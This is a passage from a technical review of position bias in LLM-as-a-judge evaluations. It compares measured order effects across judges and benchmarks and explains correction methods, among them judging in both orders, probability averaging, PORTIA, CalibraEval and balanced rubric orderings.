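*BayesJudge* reports the most extreme recent result. Its three judges compared pairs of news summaries from SummEval, judging each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times.

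The results table does not give the total number of pairs, but the main experiments use a sample of 1,000. If the counts refer to that sample, order affected 91% of Haiku 4.5's verdicts, 33% of GPT-4o-mini's and 14% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The researchers did not measure how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. But chance would not produce a split of 794 to 1, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changes its verdict on a repeat.

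The paper also estimates how strongly each judge leans. Being shown first lowers a summary's log-odds of winning by 4.7 with Haiku 4.5, 1.1 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (each figure is twice the paper's coefficient). Leaving ties aside, the first of two equally good summaries would win about 1% of the time with Haiku 4.5, 24% with GPT-4o-mini and 45% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is compatible with no lean.

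Haiku 4.5 had to reply with a single letter (A, B, or C for a tie) and no explanation. Haiku 5.5, the later model in the table of LLM judges, wrote an explanation before choosing, had no tie option and judged different material. The two results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

An early version of the benchmark JudgeSense cannot support claims that some judges always answer A, because it showed the correct answer first in every pair. A judge that always answered A would have looked perfect. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe this flaw and the withdrawal of that version in *JudgeSense*. Their new version measures the effect of rewording the instruction, so it contains no estimate of position bias.

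### Answers of similar quality

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how the quality gap between answers affects judges' consistency. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their quality is similar. Each judge compared every pair of answers to a question in both orders and could declare a tie.

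| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy set | Inconsistent pairs, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
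| Human graders | 14.5% | 33.2% |

For most of the judges, inconsistency roughly tripled from the easy to the hard set. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was more consistent than GPT-5 Chat on both sets, so a model's size or reputation is a poor substitute for testing its consistency.

The human figures come from 20 graduate students, who judged a sample of 50 questions. A different person judged each order, so these figures include disagreement between people and do not measure human position bias.

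The figures for the models have a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues did not subtract the changes that occur when a judge receives the same prompt again, so the table combines the effects of order and chance. Some rates are still too high for chance alone to explain. A judge that ignores order and can answer A, B or tie is inconsistent on at most two thirds of pairs, and it reaches that limit only if it picks among the three at random. In a separate test on 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76.2%, so order must have affected its verdicts. Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%, which chance could in principle explain.

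Six models trained specifically for judging, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were also inconsistent, on 44% to 76% of the pairs in the hard set.

### Judge, task, quality gap and length

Shi and colleagues collected more than 150,000 judgments to find out what makes the order effect larger or smaller. Most of their judges are now old, but the study covers more judges and tasks than the other studies. One answer in each pair came from Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and from a human on DevBench. The table shows ten of the judges. The lean is the study's preference fairness score, which is positive when a judge favors the answer in the second slot.

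| Judge | Consistency on MT-Bench | Lean on MT-Bench | Consistency on DevBench | Lean on DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.79 | −0.04 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
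| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.54 | −0.45 |

Consistency on MT-Bench ranges from 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the judge, but the task can matter even more. Llama 4 Scout looks like a decent judge on MT-Bench, but on DevBench it picks the second slot almost regardless of content. Gemini 1.5 Pro does much better on DevBench than on MT-Bench, although 13% of its DevBench judgments failed. Even within MT-Bench, GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on coding questions and less consistent on other kinds. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will do on a different task.

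Shi and colleagues then used a stepwise regression to compare possible causes. This method adds and removes variables one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction enough to justify a more complicated model. The judge, the task, the models that wrote the answers and the quality gap all helped predict the order effect. The length of the answers added very little, so shortening them is unlikely to remove position bias. The lengths of the question and of the whole prompt did not matter.

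The quality gap had the clearest influence, and every judge was more consistent when one system was much better than the other. This pattern is partly circular because of how the researchers define the gap. SAGE is better evidence because its two sets differ in who wrote the answers. The teacher ratings in *Pair Difficulty Matters* also avoid the circularity, and all three studies show the same pattern.

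Different judges also tend to struggle with the same pairs. In Shi and colleagues' main experiment, at least 80% of the 15 judges agreed with one another on more than half of MT-Bench, and position bias appeared mostly where the judges disagreed. Across all their bias tests, not just the one for position, Lukassen and colleagues found that a prompt that flipped the verdicts of typed decision models usually flipped those of the 2026 LLM judges too. Passing an unstable verdict to a second model may therefore help less than one would hope.

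### Three answers instead of two

Consistency falls when the judge picks the best of three answers. Shi and colleagues tested four judges on lists of three MT-Bench answers, presenting each list in all three rotations.

| Judge | Pairs | Lists of three | Pairs, adjusted for chance | Lists, adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
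| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The raw figures make lists look worse for every judge. The last two columns allow for the lower consistency of random picking on lists (1/9, against 1/2 on pairs), with 0 for random picking and 1 for perfect consistency:

adjusted consistency = (observed − random)/(1 − random)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on lists, this gives (0.67 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.11) = 0.63, almost the same as for pairs. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo does clearly worse on lists, and 12% of its list judgments failed. The adjustment ignores ties, and the lists and pairs contained different combinations of models, so small differences in the last two columns mean little. The figures suggest that adding a third answer does not make a capable judge much more sensitive to order, but they don't cover longer lists.

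### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because some tested newer models than others, as the comparison on the same 439 pairs shows. But a recent model can still have a large order effect, as GPT-5.4-mini did in *Pair Difficulty Matters*.

The share of near-ties in a test set can change a result just as much, so two research teams could correctly report different rates for the same judge. At its rates on SAGE, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be inconsistent on 9% of pairs if one pair in ten were hard, and on 23% if nine in ten were.

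Allowing ties can raise or lower the measured order effect. A judge looks more consistent if it calls a close pair a tie in both orders, and less consistent if it declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other. In *BayesJudge*, 908 of Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's changed with the order. In 113 and 36 of these cases, respectively, the judge did not choose the same slot both times, probably because one of the two verdicts was a tie. If these cases were not counted as order-dependent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share would fall from 14% to 11% of a sample of 1,000.

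It is harder to tell how much an explanation helps. The LLM judges of 2026 that explained their choice had small order effects, while Haiku 4.5 and the typed decision models gave no explanation and had larger ones. Feng and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model with adjustable reasoning, became somewhat more consistent when it reasoned for longer. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o explained their choices too, on the same 439 pairs, and order still changed many of their verdicts, so an explanation is not enough by itself. Measuring its effect would require testing the same model on the same pairs, with and without an explanation.

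Finally, studies use "position bias" to mean different quantities. The same verdicts give Claude Haiku 5.5 a position consistency of 85%, a flip rate of 15%, an excess flip rate of 6 points and a lean towards one slot of at most 2 points. The figure for Haiku 4.5, 87% (794 of 908), is a different measure because it is a share of the order-dependent cases only. That result is alarming because there were 908 such cases.

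### Which judges need correction

In the table below, "correction" means asking the judge in both orders or using another method that removes the order effect, and "check" means an audit.

| Judge or use | Measured effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a short explanation | excess of 1 to 3 points | check |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, with a short explanation | excess of 6 points, possibly 9 or 10 | correct, unless a larger audit shows an acceptable effect |
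| Typed decision models | excess of 8 to 24 points | correct |
| GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | excess of 21 and 37 points | correct or replace |
| Open models with up to 8 billion parameters | 39% or more inconsistent on SAGE's hard set | correct |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, replying with a single letter | about 90% of verdicts order-dependent | replace, or change the prompt and audit again |

The recommendation for Haiku 4.5 is stricter because, in about four in five verdicts, it chose the second answer because of its position. Showing such a judge the answers in both orders would mostly produce contradictory verdicts, leaving few usable preferences.

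Whether to correct for order depends on the use as well as the judge. In best-of-N selection and in training, all the answers usually come from one model. This is also true of SAGE's hard set, where even the most consistent judge contradicted itself on a quarter of the pairs. Correcting for order is therefore sensible in these uses, even if the judge did well on a general benchmark. When comparing a strong system with a weak one, checking for an order effect will often be enough.

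These recommendations may not hold for a new model version or prompt. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models that were at most a few weeks old and expect their results to become outdated quickly. Anyone running an evaluation for months should fix the model version where the provider allows it and repeat the audit whenever the version or prompt changes.

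## Judging each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts

The simplest correction for order is to show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. This works with any model, but the two verdicts sometimes contradict each other, so the evaluation needs a rule for combining them. That rule affects how far apart two systems appear to be.

### The rules and what they guarantee

With one call per pair, the analyst chooses at random which answer goes first and accepts the verdict. With two calls, one in each order, the analyst can count a disagreement as a tie or drop the pair. The analyst can also average numbers from the two calls, such as scores or the probability that an answer is better.

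| Rule | Calls per pair | Same result for a pair in any order? | Share of wins for the better answer in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | no, fair only on average | 0.585 |
| Disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | yes | 0.585 |
| Disagreements dropped | 2 | yes | 0.69 |
| Average of the probabilities | 2 | yes | 0.585 |
| Average of the log-odds | 2 | yes | 0.599 |

The two-call rules and score averaging are order-invariant because swapping the answers only exchanges the two prompts, and both methods treat the prompts alike. A judge that answers at random may still give a different result when the whole procedure is rerun, but the order of the answers doesn't cause the difference. Averaging stops being order-invariant if the software returns A by default when the average is exactly even, because this favors the first slot.

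Across many pairs, random order gives neither system an advantage, which is enough for a ranking. It doesn't remove the bias from any single verdict, so a training reward or a best-of-N choice based on one call still depends on which answer was randomly placed first.

### A worked example

Suppose answer X is better than answer Y by 0.4 in log-odds. A judge without an order effect would choose X with a probability of 0.599. This judge, however, adds 0.8 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first:

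X first: 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so X wins with probability 0.77

X second: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so X wins with probability 0.40

Averaging the probabilities gives 0.585, slightly below the true value of 0.599. Randomizing the order gives the same 0.585 in the long run, and so does the tie rule if a tie counts as half a win. Averaging the log-odds gives (1.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.4, which is the true gap and corresponds to 0.599.

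Dropping disagreements leaves only the pairs where the same answer wins in both orders. If the two verdicts are independent, X wins both with probability 0.77 × 0.40 = 0.31 and Y with probability 0.23 × 0.60 = 0.14, so X gets 69% of the remaining pairs. In log-odds this is 0.8, twice the true gap. The order effect cancels out when the two log-odds are added, so the gap doubles whatever the size of the effect, even for a judge that ignores order.

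Real verdicts are not fully independent, because most judges rarely change their verdict when given the same prompt again. At the other extreme, each prompt always gets the same verdict, and chance affects only which pairs are in the test. Dropping then gives 0.63 in the example, which is still too high.

A larger order effect changes the picture considerably.

| Order effect | X wins when first | X wins when second | Average of the probabilities | Average of the log-odds | Verdicts disagree (independent draws) |
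|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.585 | 0.599 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.599 | 78% |
| 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.504 | 0.599 | 98% |

These sizes are realistic, since the estimates in *BayesJudge* range from 0.2 to 4.7. They favour the second slot, but the direction doesn't affect the averages. In the last row, the average of the probabilities hardly shows which answer is better.

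### Why averaging probabilities shrinks the gap

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, give a formula for this loss. Let D be the judge's preference for the first slot between two equally good answers, meaning the probability that the first wins minus the probability that the second wins. With an order effect of b, D equals tanh(b/2). For nearly equal answers, averaging the probabilities then shrinks the gap by a fixed factor:

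apparent gap ≈ true gap × (1 − D²)

For b = 0.8, D is 0.38 and the factor is 0.86, so the gap of 0.4 appears to be 0.34. For b = 2, the factor is 0.42 and the gap appears to be 0.17. The gap appears smaller because a strong slot preference pushes both probabilities towards 0 or 1, where a small difference in quality hardly changes them.

The loss also occurs in real data. Liu and colleagues estimated how sensitive 15 judges were to differences in quality, first from verdicts averaged over both orders and then with a model that included the order effect. For a typical judge, the first estimate was 93% of the second, but it was only 54% for Llama 4 Scout and 71% for gemma-3n-E4B. Anyone who selects or weights judges by the first estimate could therefore discard a judge that detects quality differences well enough but strongly favours one position.

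The shrinkage matters less when a single judge ranks the systems, because it pulls every system towards the middle without favouring either one in a comparison. However, the smaller differences take more pairs to detect.

Averaging log-odds avoids the loss only if the order adds the same amount of log-odds each time. It also gives extreme probabilities a lot of weight. If a judge gives X a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.30 in the other, averaging the probabilities gives 0.645, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.87. Lukassen and colleagues note that Jev, one of their typed decision models, rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so 0.997 becomes 1, which has infinite log-odds. An analyst has to cap such values, and the choice of cap affects the result.

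For a single pair with one call per order, both averages always give the same winner. X wins whenever its probability in one order exceeds Y's probability in the other, and converting to log-odds doesn't change which number is larger. The choice between them therefore matters only if the evaluation uses the strength of the preference, for example as a reward.

### What to do with contradictory verdicts

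Counting a disagreement as a tie is still standard advice, for example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and is a sensible default for judges that return only text. Dropping disagreements is harder to defend. They occur mostly on near-ties, so the remaining pairs are easier than the original set and the judge appears more accurate. In the earlier example of 200 pairs, the judge's accuracy is 72.5% if disagreements count as ties and 80% (120 of 150) if they are dropped.

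If the judge returns probabilities, though, ties discard useful information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of combining the orders. One took the judge's most probable verdict in each order and combined the two verdicts, while the other averaged the probabilities over both orders before taking the most probable verdict. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and ties allowed and counted as half right, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known preference, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. Both methods are equally accurate when the two verdicts agree, so the whole gain comes from contradictory pairs. The judge was often more confident in the order where it was right.

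Naming a winner on such pairs raised the mean squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265. A tie always has a squared error of 0.25, while a declared winner has an error of 0 if right and 1 if wrong, so declaring one reduces the error only if it is right more than 75% of the time. Keeping a graded preference instead left accuracy at about 73% and lowered the error to between 0.21 and 0.22.

Averaging probabilities helps much less when a strong judge explains its verdict first. After GPT-4o had written an explanation, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, because the explanation had already determined the verdict. In a version of the test without ties, averaging the probabilities instead of the verdicts raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.4% to 88.6% with an explanation and from 89.7% to 90.5% without one. Llama 3.1 8B gained more in both cases, rising from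 68.9% to 74.2% with an explanation and from 58.9% to 68.6% without one, but it was still more accurate with the explanation.

### Both orders or more questions?

An evaluation limited to 1,000 calls can judge 500 pairs in both orders or 1,000 pairs once each in random order. If the goal is to estimate a win rate, the better choice depends on the size of the order effect. Suppose the judge in the example never changes its verdict on a repeat, and the quality gap varies around 0.4 across pairs. With an order effect of 0.8, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 pairs in random order and 1.7 for 500 pairs in both orders, so judging more pairs gives a slightly more precise estimate. With an order effect of 2, the standard error is 1.6 points for random order and 1.1 for both orders.

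Randomizing the order is therefore reasonable when ranking systems with a stable judge and enough questions. Judging each pair in both orders is better when the judge is strongly biased, and necessary when individual verdicts matter. It also shows how often the two verdicts disagree, so it can reveal whether a model update has made the judge less consistent.

### Balanced position calibration

Judges that return scores allow a variant that needs no access to probabilities. Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2023 under the name balanced position calibration, together with a change to the prompt. The complete procedure works as follows:

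1. Ask the judge to write its explanation first and then score both answers from 1 to 10.
2. Sample three such replies, so that the result doesn't hang on a single explanation.
3. Swap the answers and sample three more.
4. Average the six scores of each answer. The answer with the higher average wins.

If the first slot adds a fixed number of points, each answer gets the bonus in three of its six scores, so it cancels out. It doesn't cancel fully if the top of the scale cuts off part of one answer's bonus. Suppose the maximum is 10, X deserves 9 points and Y 8, and the first slot adds 2. X gets 10 instead of 11 when it comes first and 9 when it comes second, while Y gets 10 and 8. The averages are 9.5 and 9, so the difference is half a point instead of one.

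The researchers compared the judges' results with the majority vote of three people on 80 pairs of answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, explanation afterwards | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, three samples in one order | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, six samples in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
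| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The paper's headline gains of 9.8 points for GPT-4 and 14.3 for ChatGPT come from comparing the first row with the last. Comparing the last two rows, which cost the same, is the fairest test of the swap itself. The swap added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or one to three questions out of 80. Most of the improvement came from explaining first and sampling repeatedly. The swap's small effect is not surprising, because the one-order figures are averages over 100 random assignments of the order, which had already removed any advantage for one system.

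The six replies can also be used to identify doubtful pairs. Wang and colleagues turned each reply into a win, tie or loss for one answer and calculated the entropy of the results, −Σ p × ln p, where p is the share of each result. The entropy is 0 for six wins and 0.69 for three wins and three losses. They sent the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy to human graders, which raised agreement to 73.8% for GPT-4 and 71.3% for ChatGPT. Part of this gain is automatic if the graders' labels were also the reference. In that case, replacing a random 20% of the verdicts with the reference would lift GPT-4 to 70%, so choosing by entropy would account for about 4 points of its 11-point gain.

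### PORTIA: splitting and interleaving the answers

*Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents PORTIA, a system designed to prevent contradictory verdicts instead of averaging them. It is based on the assumption that long answers are hard to compare as a whole, so it cuts them into parts and puts matching parts next to each other.

1. Find the places where each answer can be cut, which are the ends of sentences or, in program code, points that keep the structure intact.
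2. Cut both answers into three parts of roughly equal length.
3. Build a prompt with the first part of X, the first part of Y, the second part of X and so on. Ask the judge, then ask again with Y's part leading each time. If the verdicts agree, stop.
4. If they disagree, search for the cuts that give matching parts the most words in common, and ask in both orders again.
5. If the verdicts still disagree, return no verdict.

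Each answer keeps all its text in the original sequence. Very short answers go to the judge unsplit. Judging a pair takes two calls if the first attempt succeeds and four if it doesn't.

The researchers tested six judges on MT-Bench questions with three prompt formats. When the prompt asked directly which answer was better, the share of consistent verdicts rose from 93% to 97% for GPT-4, from 78% to 89% for GPT-3.5 and from 28% to 83% for Claude 2. The gains were much smaller with a format that put the preference on a single rating scale, where GPT-4 rose only from 61.5% to 63.5% and Qwen from 8% to 9%. Coding questions made up the largest share of the failures, at 17%.

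Part of the improvement comes from the second attempt. PORTIA stops as soon as two verdicts agree, so a judge that chose between the two answers by coin toss would go from 50% to 75% consistency without getting any better. Agreement with people is stronger evidence of improvement. On 80 pairs that five experts had also judged, it rose from 55% to 64% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 65% for GPT-4. Claude 2 went from 6% to 48%, but 6% is so low that the researchers probably counted contradictory verdicts as wrong.

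PORTIA is order-invariant, at least for a judge whose verdicts don't vary by chance, because it accepts a verdict only if both orders agree. This leaves some pairs without a verdict, which again have to be counted as ties or dropped. The judge also sees a text that no user would read, which could make an answer's coherence harder to assess. There is little reason to use PORTIA with the most stable judges of 2026, because simply swapping the answers leaves few contradictions to resolve.

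### CalibraEval: correcting the probabilities

*CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the second call for most pairs. It estimates from a sample how strongly a judge favours a letter or a slot, then corrects the probabilities for all pairs. It needs no human labels but requires access to the probabilities the judge assigns to the letters A and B.

Each pair in the sample goes to the judge in three versions. The first is the ordinary prompt, where the judge gives the letter A a probability of s₀. For the second, the answers change places but keep their letters, which gives s₁. For the third, each answer gets the other's letter, which gives s₂. The method then looks for a function g that turns these numbers into corrected probabilities and makes the following sum over all pairs as small as possible:

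[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − 0.5 × [g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

The first term is zero if an answer keeps its probability when its letter changes. The second is zero if swapping the answers' positions has no effect. The third rewards distinguishing between the answers, because without it a function that always returned 0.5 would be a perfect solution.

Suppose a judge biased toward the letter A returns 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. These values give a sum of 0.055 without correction. A function that reduces them to 0.65, 0.60 and 0.35 lowers the sum to −0.0425, because 0.65 and 0.35 now add up to 1.

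The only restriction on g is that a higher original probability can't lead to a lower corrected one. The algorithm sorts the probabilities from the sample and makes g rise from one to the next in steps of adjustable height. Gradient descent finds the heights that minimize the sum by changing them little by little. A final fit fills in the values between the steps.

The table shows how well the verdicts agreed across the swaps, measured by Fleiss' kappa times 100 and averaged over three benchmarks. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 100 means perfect agreement. The middle column shows results for a simpler remedy, asking the judge in the prompt to ignore order.

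| Judge | No correction | Instruction in the prompt | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.1 | 25.2 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.6 | 24.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 15.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 35.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.5 |

CalibraEval improved every judge, but weak judges remained inconsistent and GPT-4o hardly changed. Accuracy also rose slightly, for example from 65.3% to 67.1% for ChatGPT on RewardBench.

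The method applies the same function to every pair. This removes a general preference for one slot or letter, but it can't make a judge order-invariant, because no single function can correct a judge that favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

Its advantage is that it needs fewer calls. For ChatGPT, using a sample of 10% of the pairs gave more than 85% of the improvement from using them all. With three calls for each pair in the sample and one for each of the others, this averages 1.2 calls per pair, compared with 2 for judging every pair in both orders.

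### Telling the judge to ignore order

Many prompts include an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommends this. But in the comparison above, the instruction reduced consistency for five of the six judges. It also included requests to disregard length and letters, so the request about order may not have caused all of the decline.

Every prompt that Lukassen and colleagues sent also contained such an instruction, and all eight typed decision models still had a position bias. They conclude that the request must be designed to remove the bias, for example by asking in both orders. The study didn't test prompts without the instruction, so it is unknown whether the instruction helped the LLM judges of 2026. Anyone who wants to include it can check its effect by running the audit with and without it.

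### What the second call gains, and how to save it

Asking in both orders removes the position bias but improves accuracy only slightly. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities of their typed decision models over both orders, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Only the largest gain, from 65.6% to 69.5% for Tev1 4B, was clearly distinguishable from zero. The gains are small because the better answer came first in half of the original prompts, so the bias helped about as often as it hurt, and because the order mostly changes close verdicts, on which the judges are unreliable anyway.

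The second call doubles the cost, but running Jev in both orders still costs far less than running any of the LLM judges once. In October 2026, 1,000 judgments cost about $0.04 with Jev and $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

If a judge returns probabilities, they are a good guide to which verdicts will flip, which can save money when the judge is expensive. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study of Jev in which reversing the order flipped 46% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 with a probability of 0.9 or more. Repeating only the verdicts below 0.9 would have missed just those three flips.

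Shaik and colleagues tried to predict from a judge's activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces while processing a prompt, whether its verdict would flip when the answers were swapped. They recorded the activations just before the judge wrote its verdict and trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to make the prediction. The training data came from 534 JudgeBench pairs, each judged in both orders, and the probe was always tested on questions it had not seen.

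The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a pair that flips gets a higher risk score than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probes reached 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.64 for Qwen3 1.7B, 0.76 for Qwen3 4B and 0.85 for Qwen3 8B. These scores were 0.06 to 0.11 higher than those of a predictor that used the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two letters, the lengths of the answers and the judge's choice. On MT-Bench, the probes reached 0.69 to 0.85 without further training.

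A single verdict is least reliable on the pairs whose verdicts flip. In the first order tried, the judges were right on only 47–51% of these pairs, about the same as chance. Evaluators could therefore declare a tie or ask a person when the risk score is high, even without a second call.

The study did not test how many calls a probe would save, so the figures here are rough estimates that assume the risk scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width. To catch 90% of the flips on JudgeBench, Qwen3 8B would need a second call for about 60% of the pairs and Llama 3.1 8B for about 84%. That is a modest saving for the effort of training a probe, and users of closed models can't train one because they can't see the activations.

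Skipping the second call for some pairs also gives up order invariance. A verdict can look reliable in one order and doubtful in the other, so the order used in the first call may determine whether there is a second. Choosing that order at random at least keeps the procedure fair on average.

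## Ranking several answers

With more than two answers, the judging format determines how many calls a ranking takes and how the order of the answers can affect it. For six answers to one question, scoring each one separately takes 6 calls. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 30 calls, because there are 15 pairs. A listwise prompt ranks all six in one call, but the answers can be listed in 720 orders, which is far too many to try.

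### Scoring each answer separately

Pointwise scores don't depend on the order of the answers, but they often tie. In their study of judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B score RewardBench answers from 1 to 9 without an explanation. When they used each answer's most probable score, 17% of pairs tied for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. A scale from 1 to 99 lowered Llama's rate to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%.

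A better remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score is 7.4 instead of 7. Among the pairs that had tied, the better answer had the higher average about 70% of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

Whether scoring or comparing answers is more accurate depends on the judge. GPT-4o did better when it chose between two answers, and Llama did better when it scored each one separately. For a small judge, pointwise scoring can therefore remove the order effect and improve accuracy.

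A judge's separate scores often disagree with its pairwise verdicts. Feng and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same result for 13 judges. GPT-5 Chat had the highest agreement, with 78% on the easy set and 42% on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent pairwise judge, had 69% and 33%. Picking at random among a win, a loss and a tie would give 33%. Tied scores probably explain much of the drop on the hard set.

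### The order of the rubric

Pointwise prompts often include a rubric that describes what each score, usually from 1 to 5, means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* shows that the order of these descriptions affects which score the judge picks.

The researchers used ten versions of the rubric. Five were rotations of the usual order (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five were rotations of the reverse order. Each score therefore appeared twice in every position. Over the ten versions, a judge that ignored the order would pick each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the answers were. The test covered six open models and four datasets. The table shows three of the models on the SummEval summaries.

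| Judge | Picked the first option | Picked the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The last option in the rubric's usual order is 5, so a judge like Gemma 3 27B will tend to give too many fives. This makes ties between good answers more likely.

The researchers then compared three ways of spending ten calls on each answer: the ten balanced versions, ten random orders, and ten repeats of the usual order. Average scores from the balanced versions correlated better with human ratings than those from the repeats in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and were never clearly worse. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083. Random orders did practically as well as the balanced ones. Three balanced versions gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, while ten repeats of the usual order gave only 8%.

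The top-ranked answer changed more than these correlations suggest. With four answers per question, the balanced versions and the usual order ranked different answers first on 15% to 41% of the questions. This may overstate the effect of order, because repeating the same prompt ten times with random sampling switched off mostly produces the same whole number, so many answers tie. Averaging over different orders breaks these ties. This would explain why the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of the questions even for GPT-OSS-120B, which hardly favoured any position.

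Changing the prompt helped less than changing the order. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the measured bias by 1%, and writing the rubric as running text increased it by 21%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Scales with two or nine options were usually more biased than those with three or five.

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Moving a criterion to another place in the list shifted its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Asking about each criterion in a separate call avoids this but multiplies the number of calls. If every answer gets the same rubric in the same order, the ranking still doesn't depend on the order of the answers, though the scores may be less accurate.

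### Listwise prompts in several orders

Cyclic rotation uses six prompts to put each of six answers in every slot once, and audits of longer lists use it too. But it keeps neighbours together. For example, if the first prompt lists the answers as A-B-C-D-E-F, B comes directly after A in five of the six prompts.

A balanced Latin square also varies the neighbours. For six answers, it looks like this:

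```
A B F C E D
B C A D F E
C D B E A F
D E C F B A
E F D A C B
F A E B D C
```

The first row starts with A, then takes the remaining letters alternately from the front and the back of the alphabet, which gives A B F C E D. Each later row replaces every letter in the row above with the next one, with A following F. Each answer then occupies every slot once and comes directly after every other answer exactly once. It also comes before each other answer, directly or not, in three of the six prompts. This construction needs an even number of answers. Five answers usually require two squares, with ten orders in total.

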